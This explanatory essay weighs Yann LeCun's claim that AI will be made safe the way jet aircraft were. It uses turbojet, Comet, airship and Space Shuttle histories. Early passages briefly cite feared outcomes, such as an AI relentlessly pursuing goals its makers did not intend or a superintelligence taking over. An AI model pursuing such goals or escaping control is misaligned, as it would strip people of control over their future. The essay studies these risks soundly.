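# The Aviation Analogy for AI Safety: Can AI Be Made Safe the Way Jet Aircraft Were?

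## What is the argument that AI will be made safe the way aircraft were?

The aviation analogy holds that engineers will make very capable artificial intelligence (AI) safe the way they made jet aircraft safe: someone first finds a design that works, and then many people spend decades testing it and finding and correcting its faults. Its best-known proponent is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all of today's AI. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and now leads AMI Labs, a company he founded. In his view, AI safety is a hard engineering problem of a familiar kind, and people who fear that advanced AI will escape human control are demanding answers before anyone could have them.

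A turbojet is an aircraft engine that compresses incoming air, burns fuel in it and drives the hot gas out at the back, which pushes the aircraft forward. On its way out, the gas spins a turbine that powers the compressor. The parts turn so fast and in such heat that a small flaw can wreck the engine, which is why Yann LeCun likes the example. In *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 interview in TIME, he said that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes real expertise.

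A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and chatbots run on such models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI agent, usually built around such a model, takes actions as well as answering questions. It runs programs, uses websites and works through long tasks with little supervision. Human-level AI would match people across the range of intellectual work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

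In this dispute, "AI safety" means keeping very capable systems from doing grave harm, including ending human control over the future. Elsewhere the term can cover anything from fair hiring software to reliable self-driving cars. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who debated LeCun in Toronto in June 2023, described three feared outcomes to The Hub, a Canadian publication. An AI might relentlessly pursue a goal that does not match ours. A person might order a perfectly obedient AI to kill as many people as possible. Or companies and armies that keep humans in charge might lose out to those that hand their decisions to machines, until people are neither needed nor in control. LeCun applies the analogy mostly to the first fear. That fear concerns a technical problem researchers call alignment, which is getting a system to pursue what its makers intend. A guardrail is a constraint meant to keep an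 AI system's actions within set limits.

### LeCun's versions of the comparison

LeCun has made the comparison many times, with different aircraft and different dates. In a Twitter post from around spring 2023, he likened discussing AI safety to discussing airliner safety in 1890. He wrote that arguments about risks and safety mechanisms were premature until there was a basic design for a system that could credibly reach human-level intelligence.

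At a press event in June 2023 attended by the BBC and others, LeCun said that worrying about the safety of human-level AI was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, since human-level AI, like the turbojet in 1930, had not yet been invented. BANG Showbiz's *'Godfather of AI' plays down fears over technology's treat to humanity* reports the remark and his addition that turbojets "were eventually made incredibly reliable and safe". The event was probably the one Meta held in Paris on 13 June, which Kahn (2023) covered for Fortune in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*. TechSpot, drawing on the BBC, also quotes LeCun as saying "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it."

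He repeated the 1930 version to The Hub before the Toronto debate of 22 June and also stated the thesis plainly, calling AI safety "just another engineering problem".

In another Twitter post, LeCun made a separate point from the one about 1930, concerning what safety work consists of, whenever it starts. He wrote that one cannot just "solve" alignment, "let alone do it in 4 years", any more than one can solve safety for turbojets, cars, rockets or human societies. OpenAI had set itself a four-year deadline for the problem in July 2023, and the post appears to be a reply. LeCun added that "Engineering-for-reliability is always a process of continuous & iterative refinement".

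LeCun made the argument most vividly in his interview with TIME. He was answering people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that a superintelligent system with even slightly wrong goals would take over as soon as somebody switched it on. LeCun replied that this was like announcing in 1960 that you will build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests, put a thousand people in it and hope it does not blow up, which nobody sensible would do. He said that airliners took decades of fine-tuning and careful engineering to become as safe as they are, and that AI is in the same situation, except that "we don't even have a good design for a superintelligent AI system yet". TIME's editors pointed out in an inserted note that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety also resulted in thousands of passenger deaths.

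In May 2024, a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote of the need to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than humans, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article. LeCun replied that there was no urgency because nobody yet had even "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a machine smarter than a house cat. He compared this to someone in 1925 declaring an urgent need to control aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers over the oceans at near the speed of sound, in a passage that Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* reposts.

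In a July 2025 conversation transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun said that some AI system doing something dangerous "to at least some humans" is about as likely as your next jetliner blowing up. Taken literally, the comparison is lopsided because it sets harm from any AI system against the failure of one particular flight. He presumably meant that a mature AI product would be about as trustworthy as a mature airliner, since he went on to say that designers would refine AI as they had refined jet engines. He also conceded that the design of objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem". The moderator, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, objected that governments regulate aviation far more heavily than AI, a difference LeCun largely denied.

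LeCun made the latest and strongest version of the argument in Seoul on 12 October 2026, during a public dispute over whether AI companies should slow down, which the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had helped to start. He said that developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place, according to 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a report for the Korean outlet iNews24. His exact words are uncertain, since an English reader has them only through a Korean news report, but it is clear enough that this goes further than the 2023 claim that AI would become safe as jets had. His stated reason was that AI evolves gradually and in many fields at once, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule humanity.

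### The argument in steps

LeCun has never set the argument out formally, and a reconstruction has to supply at least one step that he leaves unsaid. A fair version runs like this:

1. Nobody yet has a design for human-level AI.
2. Safety is a property of particular designs, so nobody can make a machine safe without knowing what kind of machine it is.
3. Builders try a new kind of machine at small scale first, and widen its use as they correct its faults.
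4. The errors they make on the way hurt some people, but not everyone.
5. Therefore repeated refinement will suffice to make human-level AI safe.

The first premise is a claim about today's technology, and a contested one, because many people in the industry think that LLMs or their close descendants will reach human level. LeCun's reasons for thinking otherwise are technical. In slides for a mathematics lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, listed what he takes to be missing: models of how the physical world works, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He added a small calculation. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Let *e* be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

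P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each token has a one per cent chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37 per cent of the time, and an answer of 500 tokens less than one per cent of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that no later token repairs an earlier mistake. LeCun concluded that the fault is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, he again denied that LLMs are a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports that in Seoul he said we still lack robots that can do what a ten-year-old does without training, and cars that can drive themselves anywhere, although teenagers learn to drive in hours.

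A good deal hangs on this premise, as LeCun himself has allowed. He told The Hub that present LLMs are "intrinsically unsafe", and that if you believe scaling them up will produce human-level intelligence, which he does not, then the resulting systems will be intrinsically unsafe too. So his confidence was never confidence that engineers could refine *any* sort of AI into safety. It was confidence about a successor design. (His tone about LLMs has softened a little. The Harvard slides say that nobody can make them factual or non-toxic, and that safety should come "by design, not by fine-tuning", whereas in Seoul he said that fine-tuning can stop them from giving dangerous answers.)

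He offers little support for the second premise beyond the example, perhaps because it seems obvious to an engineer. "So how can we make it safe if we haven't invented it yet?" he asked The Hub. The idea is that the measures that keep a turbojet from failing are specific to its blades, bearings and fuel lines, so someone who had never seen a turbojet could not work out what they should be.

LeCun disagrees with Yudkowsky most sharply over the third premise. He expects human-level AI to arrive gradually, not as a single event. In his view, builders will first make systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment that they can shut down) and make them smarter step by step. The LeCun slides predict cat-level and dog-level AI along the way, over "years to decades", and say alignment will be solved "Through trial and error and testing in sand-boxed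 systems". In another Twitter post, he says every new technology develops this way. Builders make a prototype, try it at small scale, deploy it in a limited way, fix the problems and then deploy it more widely, at which point governments set safety standards.

The fourth premise, which LeCun does not state, is that AI accidents will stay limited in size. The argument depends on this premise, and it is implicit in his examples. Even in the reckless story about the untested jet, the damage is limited to a thousand passengers, and the engineers survive with wreckage to examine and a reason to do better. This is a bounded failure, meaning one whose damage is limited enough that others survive to learn from it. LeCun does have grounds for expecting AI failures to be bounded. He argues that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, a trait he attributes to the evolution of social, hierarchical species,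 and he points out that an advanced AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch. The thousands of deaths in the TIME editors' note were terrible, but they also fit the premise because plenty of people were left alive to improve the next aircraft.

The four premises together do not quite yield the conclusion. Even if all of them are true, builders could test carefully and survive every accident without ever improving, because they cannot find out why the machine failed or because each repair introduces a new fault. The argument tacitly relies on a learning loop, in which people see a failure, survive it, trace it to its cause and fix it in every later machine. Small-scale testing and bounded failures make this loop possible but do not guarantee it.

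As a fallback, LeCun told The Hub that if AI proves impossible to make safe, people will not build it, since nobody wants a dangerous machine. He cited the nuclear-powered cars and rockets that people seriously considered in the 1950s and then abandoned as too dangerous, though he is "pretty confident" that AI will not go the same way. With this fallback, the argument no longer claims that refinement must succeed, only that it will either succeed or fail visibly while there is still time to stop.

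### Timing and method

The argument combines two claims. The timing claim is that safety work cannot usefully begin before there is a design to work on, and it depends on premises 1 and 2. The method claim is that repeated building, testing and fixing will be enough to make AI safe, and it depends on premises 3 and 4 and the learning loop. LeCun's remarks about the airliner of 1890, the aircraft of 1925 and the turbojet of 1930 are about timing. The untested transatlantic jet, the post about continuous refinement and the Seoul remark are about method.

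People tend to accept or reject the method claim and the timing claim together, but either can be true without the other. If safety is an incremental process of finding and fixing faults, and present systems are similar enough to future ones for that work to start today, then the method claim holds and the timing claim fails. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) comes close to this position. The essay rejects the hope that one brilliant idea will settle AI safety and calls instead for "defense in depth", layers of imperfect safeguards like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up, with a great deal of work both before and after deployment. LeCun could agree with most of that. But the essay also predicts that there will be no clear gap in time between AI that can do expert-level AI research and the large-scale deployment of powerful agents. If so, there will be no quiet period in which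 to start safety work on a finished design.

The reverse case, in which the timing claim is true and the method claim is false, is much more worrying. Nobody could do useful safety work before the design exists, and trial and error would not be good enough afterward, say because an early failure could be too large to recover from. That would be a reason to build very slowly or not at all. So any reassurance the aviation analogy gives comes from the method claim, not the timing claim.

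LeCun may not hold the strict form of the timing claim, that safety work is useless before a design exists. He told TIME that he had thought for years about how to make advanced AI safe, and he has proposed an architecture with built-in guardrails. By his own account, nobody had built or tested this "potential solution" when he described it to The Hub. Someone who held the strict form would have had no reason to do this work. On a milder reading, early work can outline a solution but not complete it, and urgency is unwarranted while only an outline exists.

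### What an argument by analogy has to show

In an argument by analogy, we note that one case resembles another we understand in certain ways, and infer that it will turn out the same way. The inference is strong if the new case shares the features that *explain* the success of the first and has no further feature that would undo their effect. The number of similarities matters very little. If one steel bridge has stood for fifty years, an engineer may expect a second to stand because it has the same span, steel and traffic. It is irrelevant whether the bridges are the same colour, but softer ground under the second bridge's piers could make it fail.

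By the same standard, a difference between AI and aircraft weakens the analogy only if it affects whatever made flying safe, so it is not enough to object that AI has no wings or that software is not metal. For the method claim, the relevant features are those that let the industry keep learning: engineers could test aircraft before carrying passengers, a crash killed the people aboard but did not destroy the industry, investigators could usually find the cause, the same repair worked on other aircraft, and someone made sure that builders carried it out. An advocate has to show that AI development has these features or something else that does the same job. The timing claim depends on a separate similarity, that AI today is where the turbojet was in 1930, and on nothing anyone could have done in 1930 having been able to help.

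The choice of the turbojet also needs a defence, because anyone looking back can pick a technology that ended well. The nuclear car and the nuclear rocket, which LeCun himself mentions in his fallback, had promise and serious backers, but people gave them up as too dangerous. So refinement does not eventually make every invention safe enough to use. Whether AI is more like the turbojet or the nuclear car depends on the features of AI, so the analogy cannot simply assume the answer.

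## How did jet engines and airliners become safe?

Frank Whittle, a young Royal Air Force officer, filed a patent for a turbojet in January 1930. LeCun uses that year as his example of a time when nobody could have worked on turbojet safety, and he is right that no turbojet existed yet. Whittle first ran one on the ground in 1937. Hans von Ohain, who had come up with the idea independently in Germany, built the engine that powered the first jet aircraft to fly, the Heinkel He 178, on 27 August 1939. The He 178 was experimental and flew for minutes at a time, and engineers spent the following decades making jet engines last.

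### Engines that lasted 25 hours

The German Jumo 004, which powered the Messerschmitt Me 262 fighter, was the first jet engine to go into large-scale production. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Junkers Jumo 004 Turbojet*, development began in 1937, the engine first flew in March 1942, and German factories had built more than 5,000 by the surrender in May 1945. The Future of Things, a popular technology site, puts the average life of a production engine at 25 hours. Leaking fuel started fires, the rotating parts vibrated badly, and blades broke off the turbines and compressors.

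Most of the wear came from heat. A turbine blade spins thousands of times a minute in a stream of burning gas, and the spin pulls it outward with enormous force. Metal that could easily carry this load when cold slowly stretches when hot. This stretching, called creep, continues until the blade cracks or rubs against the casing.

The Junkers engineers knew how to build a longer-lasting engine. Warbirds Resource Group's *Junkers Jumo 004 Turbojet* explains that they had built the prototypes without restrictions on materials, using nickel, cobalt and molybdenum in quantities that wartime Germany could not spare for production. For the production engine, they made the hot parts from mild steel coated with aluminium. They folded and welded hollow turbine blades from an alloy of iron, manganese and chromium, and cooled them with air from the compressor. This engine worked but wore out sooner than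 the prototypes. The 25 hours therefore reflect a shortage of metals as well as an immature design, and anyone who uses the figure as a baseline for what refinement can achieve should allow for the shortage.

After the war, manufacturers could use nickel alloys, which stay strong at high temperatures because tiny particles inside the metal stop it from deforming. Some faults appeared only after long service. *Materials Considerations for Long Life Jet Engines* (Wile, 1966) describes how long exposure to heat and stress makes the strengthening particles clump together and lets harmful new structures form in the metal. Lowering the chromium content helped prevent one of these structures but made the metal more prone to corrosion by the hot gas. At turbine temperatures, parts also survived fewer cycles of strain than a standard rule predicted. Engineers were still working on these problems in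 1966, 27 years after the first jet flight.

Engineers later learned to cast each blade as a single crystal, because creep and cracks tend to start where crystals meet. They also drilled fine holes in the blades so that cool air would spread over the surface, and added ceramic coatings. Mechanics began inspecting the inside of engines with a borescope, a thin optical probe, and scrapping the most heavily loaded discs after a fixed number of flights, worn or not. An airliner's engine today can run for 20,000 hours or more before it comes off the wing for overhaul, about 800 times the life of a production Jumo.

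Regulators let airlines rely on these engines only gradually. Until 1985, American rules generally kept twin-engined airliners within an hour's flight of an airport. Regulators then raised the limit to two hours, and in 1988 to three, for aircraft whose engines had a good enough service record. LeCun expects the use of AI to expand gradually in much the same way.

### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952. It cruised where the air is too thin to breathe, so its cabin was pressurized to the equivalent of 8,000 feet. The fuselage expanded slightly and contracted again on every flight. Repeated stress can break metal even when no single load would, the way a paper clip snaps after enough bending. Engineers call this metal fatigue. De Havilland knew about fatigue and had tested for it.

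On 2 May 1953 a Comet broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing all 43 people aboard. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* points out that the storm has always been the only official cause, though popular histories often treat this as the first of the fatigue crashes.

On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP took off from Rome. About twenty minutes later, as it climbed through 27,000 feet, a radio message from the crew stopped in mid-sentence, and witnesses on the island of Elba saw the aircraft fall into the sea in flames. All 35 people on board died, according to *Mid-air Explosion of Comet I over the Mediterranean Sea*. BOAC, the British state airline, grounded its remaining Comets. The wreckage lay on the seabed and nobody knew the cause of the crash, so de Havilland's engineers tried to correct everything that might have caused it.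 They recommended more than 60 modifications, according to This Day in Aviation.

The Comets returned to service on 23 March. Sixteen days later, one flown by South African Airways broke up over the Mediterranean, killing another 21 people. This time the aircraft lost its certification, according to Plane & Pilot's *Why Did The de Havilland Comet Jet Airliner Keep Crashing?* De Havilland's engineers had been diligent and well informed, with every reason to get it right, but their explanation of the cause was a guess, and it was wrong.

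Salvage crews recovered wreckage off Elba through the summer of 1954, using an underwater television camera. Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aviation research centre, pieced it together. They also built a water tank around the fuselage of another Comet, G-ALYU, which BOAC had donated. They filled the tank and the cabin with water, pumped more into the cabin until the pressure matched that of normal flight, then released it and repeated the cycle. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), quoted by Aerossurance, they used water because it hardly compresses. A cabin that splits therefore releases little energy, and engineers can repair it and continue the test. A cabin full of compressed air would have burst violently and destroyed much of the evidence.

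The cabin tested in the tank failed after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1 G-ALYP, Sunday 10 January 1954*. Investigators traced G-ALYP's break-up near Elba to fatigue at an opening in the cabin roof, where a fibreglass panel covered a navigation aerial. The popular account, which blames square passenger windows, is therefore slightly wrong, though stress does concentrate at the corners of any squarish opening. G-ALYP had been pressurised only 1,290 times, fewer than half as many as the fuselage in the tank. Fatigue lives vary this much even between aircraft of the same design, so testing one aircraft is a poor guide to when another will fail.

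De Havilland's own tests had pointed to a much longer life. ThinkReliability, a consultancy, lists misleading fatigue tests among the causes, along with higher stresses in the real structure than predicted. Engineers had first pumped a section of cabin well beyond its normal pressure to prove its strength, then used the same section for the fatigue test. The overload had slightly stretched the metal at the most heavily stressed points, which made the test section more resistant to fatigue than the cabins in service.

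De Havilland gave later Comets a thicker skin and rounder openings, and in October 1958 the Comet 4 opened the first transatlantic jet service. The British government had held its inquiry in public, so rivals such as Boeing could also learn from it. Designers turned to "fail-safe" structures, in which neighbouring parts can take the load if one part cracks. In 1977 a Boeing 707 freighter lost part of its tail near Lusaka and crashed, killing six. The tail had a backup part designed to carry the load if the main one failed, but nobody had noticed the main one cracking. In response, regulators required manufacturers to work out how fast cracks grow and to schedule inspections to catch them in time. In 1988 a large piece of the roof tore off an old Boeing 737 over Hawaii, and a flight attendant died. Many small cracks, each harmless alone, had joined up. The industry then added rules for ageing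 fleets.

It took over three decades and several more accidents to work through one lesson about fatigue. This history supports the method claim, but it also supports a less comfortable version of it, in which each solution works and exposes the next problem.

### The accident record

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) starts in 1959, after the Comet break-ups. Through 2025, Boeing counted 645 fatal accidents in 998 million departures, about 0.65 per million. These accidents killed 30,434 people on board and 1,282 others. TIME's editors understated the toll when they mentioned thousands of deaths in their note on LeCun's interview. Even Boeing's count leaves out Soviet- and Chinese-built jets, and all hijackings, bombings and military attacks.

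The rate has fallen steeply, which the average doesn't show. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built jets and a recent Chinese one into four generations by their technology and gives a ten-year average rate for each. For the two oldest generations, the table shows the last average before most of those jets left service.

| Generation of jet | In service from | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights |
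|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Early autopilots, dials and gauges | 2.45 |
| Second | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| Fourth | 1988 | Computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 |

The earliest years were worse than the table suggests, since both manufacturers describe a peak in the accident rate at the start of the jet age. Safety then improved partly because of better aircraft design. Airlines also began training crews to work as a team, which became standard in the 1980s, and later set up systems for managing risk across the whole company.

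The last two generations are a better comparison because both fly today under largely the same rules. The newer one's accident rate is about a third of the older one's. Airbus has an interest in this comparison because its aircraft make 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights. Airlines that can afford new aircraft may also be better run. But the biggest improvements were in the types of accident one would expect to decline if the technology was responsible. The rate of fatal crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground was 87 per cent lower in the third generation than in the second. Fatal losses of control in flight fell by 91 per cent between the third and the fourth.

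Airbus counts three fatal accidents in 35.2 million flights for all jets in 2025, or 0.09 per million flights. Neither Airbus nor Boeing includes the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet settled its cause. Adding it raises the Airbus rate to about 0.11.

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, includes that crash and also counts airliners with turbine-driven propellers. It recorded eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, with 394 deaths on board. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) adds 35 deaths outside the aircraft and calls the total the highest in seven years. In 2021–2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

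A passenger may care more about the chance of dying on any one trip. According to MIT News, Arnold Barnett of MIT found one death per 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977 and one per 2.7 million in 1998–2007, and he and a colleague later found one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk has halved roughly every nine years for half a century.

### What the learning loop needed

Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, because near misses are easier to overlook. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, gives the example of a cockpit fire, which is an "accident" if it burns the crew and an "incident" if someone puts it out in time. By recording both, the industry can learn from some failures before they kill anyone.

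The damage from each crash was also limited. The deadliest aviation accident, a collision between two jumbo jets on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. Even after a crash that large, authorities can ground the remaining aircraft while investigators work.

Investigators could also usually trace the cause. Broken metal carries marks of how it broke. De Havilland had built the Comets alike, so the fuselage in the tank failed in the same way as the aircraft off Elba, and once engineers had found the fault in one Comet, they knew what to fix in all of them. The return to service in March 1954 shows how badly things can go when the cause hasn't been found.

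The causes of accidents also did not adapt to the fixes. De Havilland thickened the Comet's skin, and although new cracks appeared in other places on other aircraft, they obeyed the same physics, so engineers could calculate where to look. A hijacker or bomber, by contrast, can change his methods when airports add a new check. Boeing and Airbus both leave such attacks out of their accident counts, which is reasonable for their purposes, but it means that the falling rates in the table show success against causes that do not adapt. Airlines still have trouble with people who can adapt. IATA says that reports of GPS spoofing, in which someone broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals, rose by 193 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

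Builders could also test aircraft before they carried passengers. Test crews fly a new airliner first, and engineers can simulate years of flights in a few weeks on a fuselage in a tank. But a test is useful only to the extent that it resembles real service, and as the misleading fatigue test on the Comet shows, it may differ in an important way that nobody has thought of.

Regulators also had to apply the lessons from accidents. *Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (Fiebig, 2019) describes how two airliners collided over Brooklyn in 1960, in circumstances much like those of a collision four years earlier. After the second collision, the FAA held a public investigation and turned its findings into binding rules. Fiebig credits this change of method with much of the later improvement, and notes that a country can enforce its rules by refusing an airline permission to land.

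Aviation still does not fully meet this last condition. IATA found that states had completed only 63 per cent of the reports that an international treaty requires on accidents from 2019 to 2023. The share was 19 per cent in Africa, which also has the highest accident rate of any region. Poorer airports and older aircraft may explain much of that high rate, however.

### Is the airliner a fair sample?

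LeCun has cited other success stories besides the turbojet. In the Toronto debate, he recalled that Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, that the Catholic Church feared the printing press, and that people once believed passengers on a fast train would be unable to breathe.

Critics object that such a list includes only technologies that survived. We still use writing, printing and trains, so the old fears about them look silly. Nobody cites asbestos insulation or radium tonics as a precedent for AI, because the people who worried about them were right. This is survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that made it through some filter. A list of feared technologies that turned out fine would look much the same whether most feared technologies turn out fine or only a few do. The same objection applies to using the airliner as a precedent for AI.

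Nobody has counted how many new technologies proved safe enough. Perhaps most did, and a defender might find that reassuring, but the result would depend heavily on which technologies were included. Ballpoint pens and zips, for example, would raise the proportion of safe technologies but have no bearing on AI. Many dangerous technologies also became safe because people took the danger seriously, so they are poor evidence that worry is misplaced.

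The fallback argument LeCun gave The Hub suggests a better answer, that dangerous technologies are missing from our lives because people gave them up. Their absence from the list would then be a sign that society sorts good inventions from bad. Sometimes society does this, but it can discard a dangerous technology only if it notices the danger and is still able to stop using it. Drivers kept using leaded petrol for nearly a century after doctors first warned about it. The harm was hard to see because it was slow and widely spread, and powerful companies profited from the fuel.

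I think LeCun's strongest reply is to drop the list and use the airliner to show how a dangerous machine can become safe. One well-understood case can show this even if many other machines never became safe. On this reading, survivorship bias doesn't refute the analogy, but it removes most of the reassurance until someone shows that AI has the conditions that aviation had.

A list of conditions drawn from a single success may also include some that did not matter and omit others that did, so it helps to look at machines that builders refined with worse results.

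### Airships and the Space Shuttle

Hydrogen airships seemed successful for a while, but passenger service ended soon after the *Hindenburg* fire. The *Graf Zeppelin* flew more than a million miles between 1928 and 1937 without injuring a passenger. But the British airship R101 crashed in France in October 1930, killing 48 of the 54 people on board, and the *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing in New Jersey in May 1937, killing 36 people.

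The *Hindenburg* fire happened in front of newsreel cameras, and the damage was limited. Investigators never agreed on what ignited the hydrogen, but everyone knew that the hydrogen had burned and that the remedy was to use helium, which doesn't burn. The designers had planned to use helium, but the United States controlled nearly all the world's supply and would not export it to Germany.

Helium alone would not have made airships safe. The US Navy flew four large helium airships, and three crashed, including the *Akron*, which went down in a storm in 1933, killing 73 people. Airships were vulnerable to bad weather because they were huge, light and slow, and engineers could not fix that by replacing a part. They might have made more progress with more time, but aeroplanes were improving quickly and few people wanted to pay for the attempt. LeCun could fairly cite the airship as an example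 of his fallback, since people saw that it was dangerous and stopped using it.

The Space Shuttle is harder for him to explain. NASA, the American space agency, had money, talent and strong incentives to learn. It flew the Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, each with a crew of seven. That is one loss in about 68 flights, or nearly 15,000 per million. Some gap between the Shuttle and airliners is expected, because getting to orbit and back is much harder than crossing an ocean, but the Shuttle's loss rate was about 160,000 times the Airbus figure for jets in 2025.

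Investigators found the cause of both accidents. Cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal in one of *Challenger*'s booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint. During *Columbia*'s launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off and damaged the wing, which failed in the heat of re-entry. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, and foam had come off many times, but the Shuttle kept returning safely and managers came to regard the damage as tolerable. After *Challenger*, NASA redesigned the joint, and it never failed in the next 110 flights. The learning loop fixed that fault but did not prevent a different one from killing *Columbia*'s crew of seven.

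Part of the trouble was that the Shuttle flew so few times. If the chance of losing a Shuttle on any flight is *p*, and flights are independent, the chance of *n* flights without a loss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So even if all 135 flights had gone perfectly, NASA could have ruled out with 95 per cent confidence only risks worse than about one in 45. The world's airlines make 135 flights in about two minutes. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident, found that some NASA managers had put the risk at one in 100,000, while working engineers had put it nearer one in 100. The Shuttle had flown only 24 times before the accident, too few to show that the managers' estimate was far too low.

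Frequent flights therefore helped make airliners safe. Airlines flew so often that even rare faults soon appeared, and manufacturers could correct them in the new designs they were bringing out. With the Shuttle, NASA had few flights to learn from and one basic design, which gave the crew no way to escape while the boosters were burning. That danger remained when NASA retired the Shuttle in 2011.

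## Is it too early to work on safety before the design exists?

In 1930, an engineer who had never heard of Whittle's patent already knew a good deal about how a turbojet would fail. LeCun's example is therefore a fair test of the claim that it is too early to work on safety before the design exists. If the claim is right, little that people knew before the turbojet should have helped make it safe.

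### What engineers knew in 1930

Railway engineers had been studying metal fatigue since the mid-nineteenth century. August Wöhler, who worked for a Prussian railway, repeatedly loaded axles and metal samples and recorded how many cycles broke them at each level of stress. Engineers still test for fatigue in much the same way.

In 1913 Charles Inglis, a Cambridge engineer, worked out how much a hole raises the stress in a metal plate. If someone pulls on a plate with an oval hole in it, the greatest stress is

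σ_max = σ(1 + 2a/b)

where σ is the stress far from the hole, *a* is half the hole's width across the direction of the pull, and *b* is half its length along it. A round hole triples the stress, and a hole four times as wide as it is long multiplies it by nine. The same principle applies to the openings in a pressurised cabin, though the sums are harder.

Steam turbines had been spinning metal blades in hot gas since the 1880s. In 1924 Wilfred Campbell of General Electric published a method for predicting the speeds at which a turbine wheel would vibrate dangerously, and jet engine designers still use it. Two years later A. A. Griffith, at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, explained that existing compressors worked badly because air was breaking away from their blades, as it does from the wing of a stalling aircraft. He proposed shaping the blades like wings.

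Aviation also had procedures that did not depend on the type of engine. An international convention of 1919 required aircraft to carry a certificate of airworthiness to cross borders. In the late 1920s, the United States introduced type certification, which requires a regulator to approve a design before it may carry passengers. Britain had employed an accident investigator since 1915. Its Air Ministry also made manufacturers run new piston engines for many hours on a test bench, and when British turbojets arrived in the 1940s, they had to pass similar tests.

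Other problems appeared only when somebody ran an engine. At Whittle's first test in April 1937, the engine kept speeding up after he closed the fuel valve because leaked fuel had pooled inside it. It did not slow down until that fuel had burned away.

Most of the hard problems required both old knowledge and new. The Junkers engineers knew that vibration could break an engine's blades, but they had to find out at what speed this would happen in the Jumo 004. They brought in a musician with perfect pitch, who stroked the blades with a violin bow and listened to the notes. The engineers then changed the shape of the blades and lowered the engine's top speed.

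| Problem | What engineers knew by 1930 | What they had to learn from jets |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Repeated loads break metal, and openings concentrate stress | How many pressurised flights a given cabin will survive |
| Vibration | Blades and discs shake violently at certain speeds | Which speeds to avoid in each engine |
| Creep | Hot metal under load slowly stretches | Which alloys and cooling methods make a blade last |
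| Compressor stall | Air can break away from compressor blades | What happens in each engine when a pilot suddenly opens the throttle |

Engineers in 1930 knew the main ways a turbojet could fail and how to test for several of them, but not the numbers, materials or shapes. If asked how to make a turbojet safe, they could have given a useful but incomplete answer. This refutes the strict timing claim, but not the milder claim that early work can only outline a solution. The Comet, for example, broke up from fatigue even though de Havilland's engineers knew everything about fatigue in the middle column of the table.

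Hindsight makes the early knowledge look more useful than it was. Engineers in 1930 also worked hard on fabric-covered wings, bracing wires and wooden propellers, and little of that helped anyone build a jet. They could not have known which of their work would still be useful. Other knowledge carried over because a turbojet is a metal machine with spinning parts and a fire inside, like machines people already had.

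The Wright brothers started with a safety problem, and their work on it helped them find a design that flew. This counts against LeCun's argument even for his other date, 1890, which seems to suit it better because nobody had yet flown an aeroplane under control. Two leading glider pilots, Otto Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher, died in crashes in the 1890s, and the Wrights concluded that the main unsolved problem was how to balance and steer an aircraft. They spent three seasons on gliders before they added an engine, and in 1903 they became the first to fly a powered aeroplane under control.

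### Is AI still in its 1930?

In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with the Google executive Manyika, LeCun said that advanced AI still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs" and that more computing power and better engineering will not solve the problem because it is scientific. A language model chooses its next word from a finite list, so it can give every word a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable.

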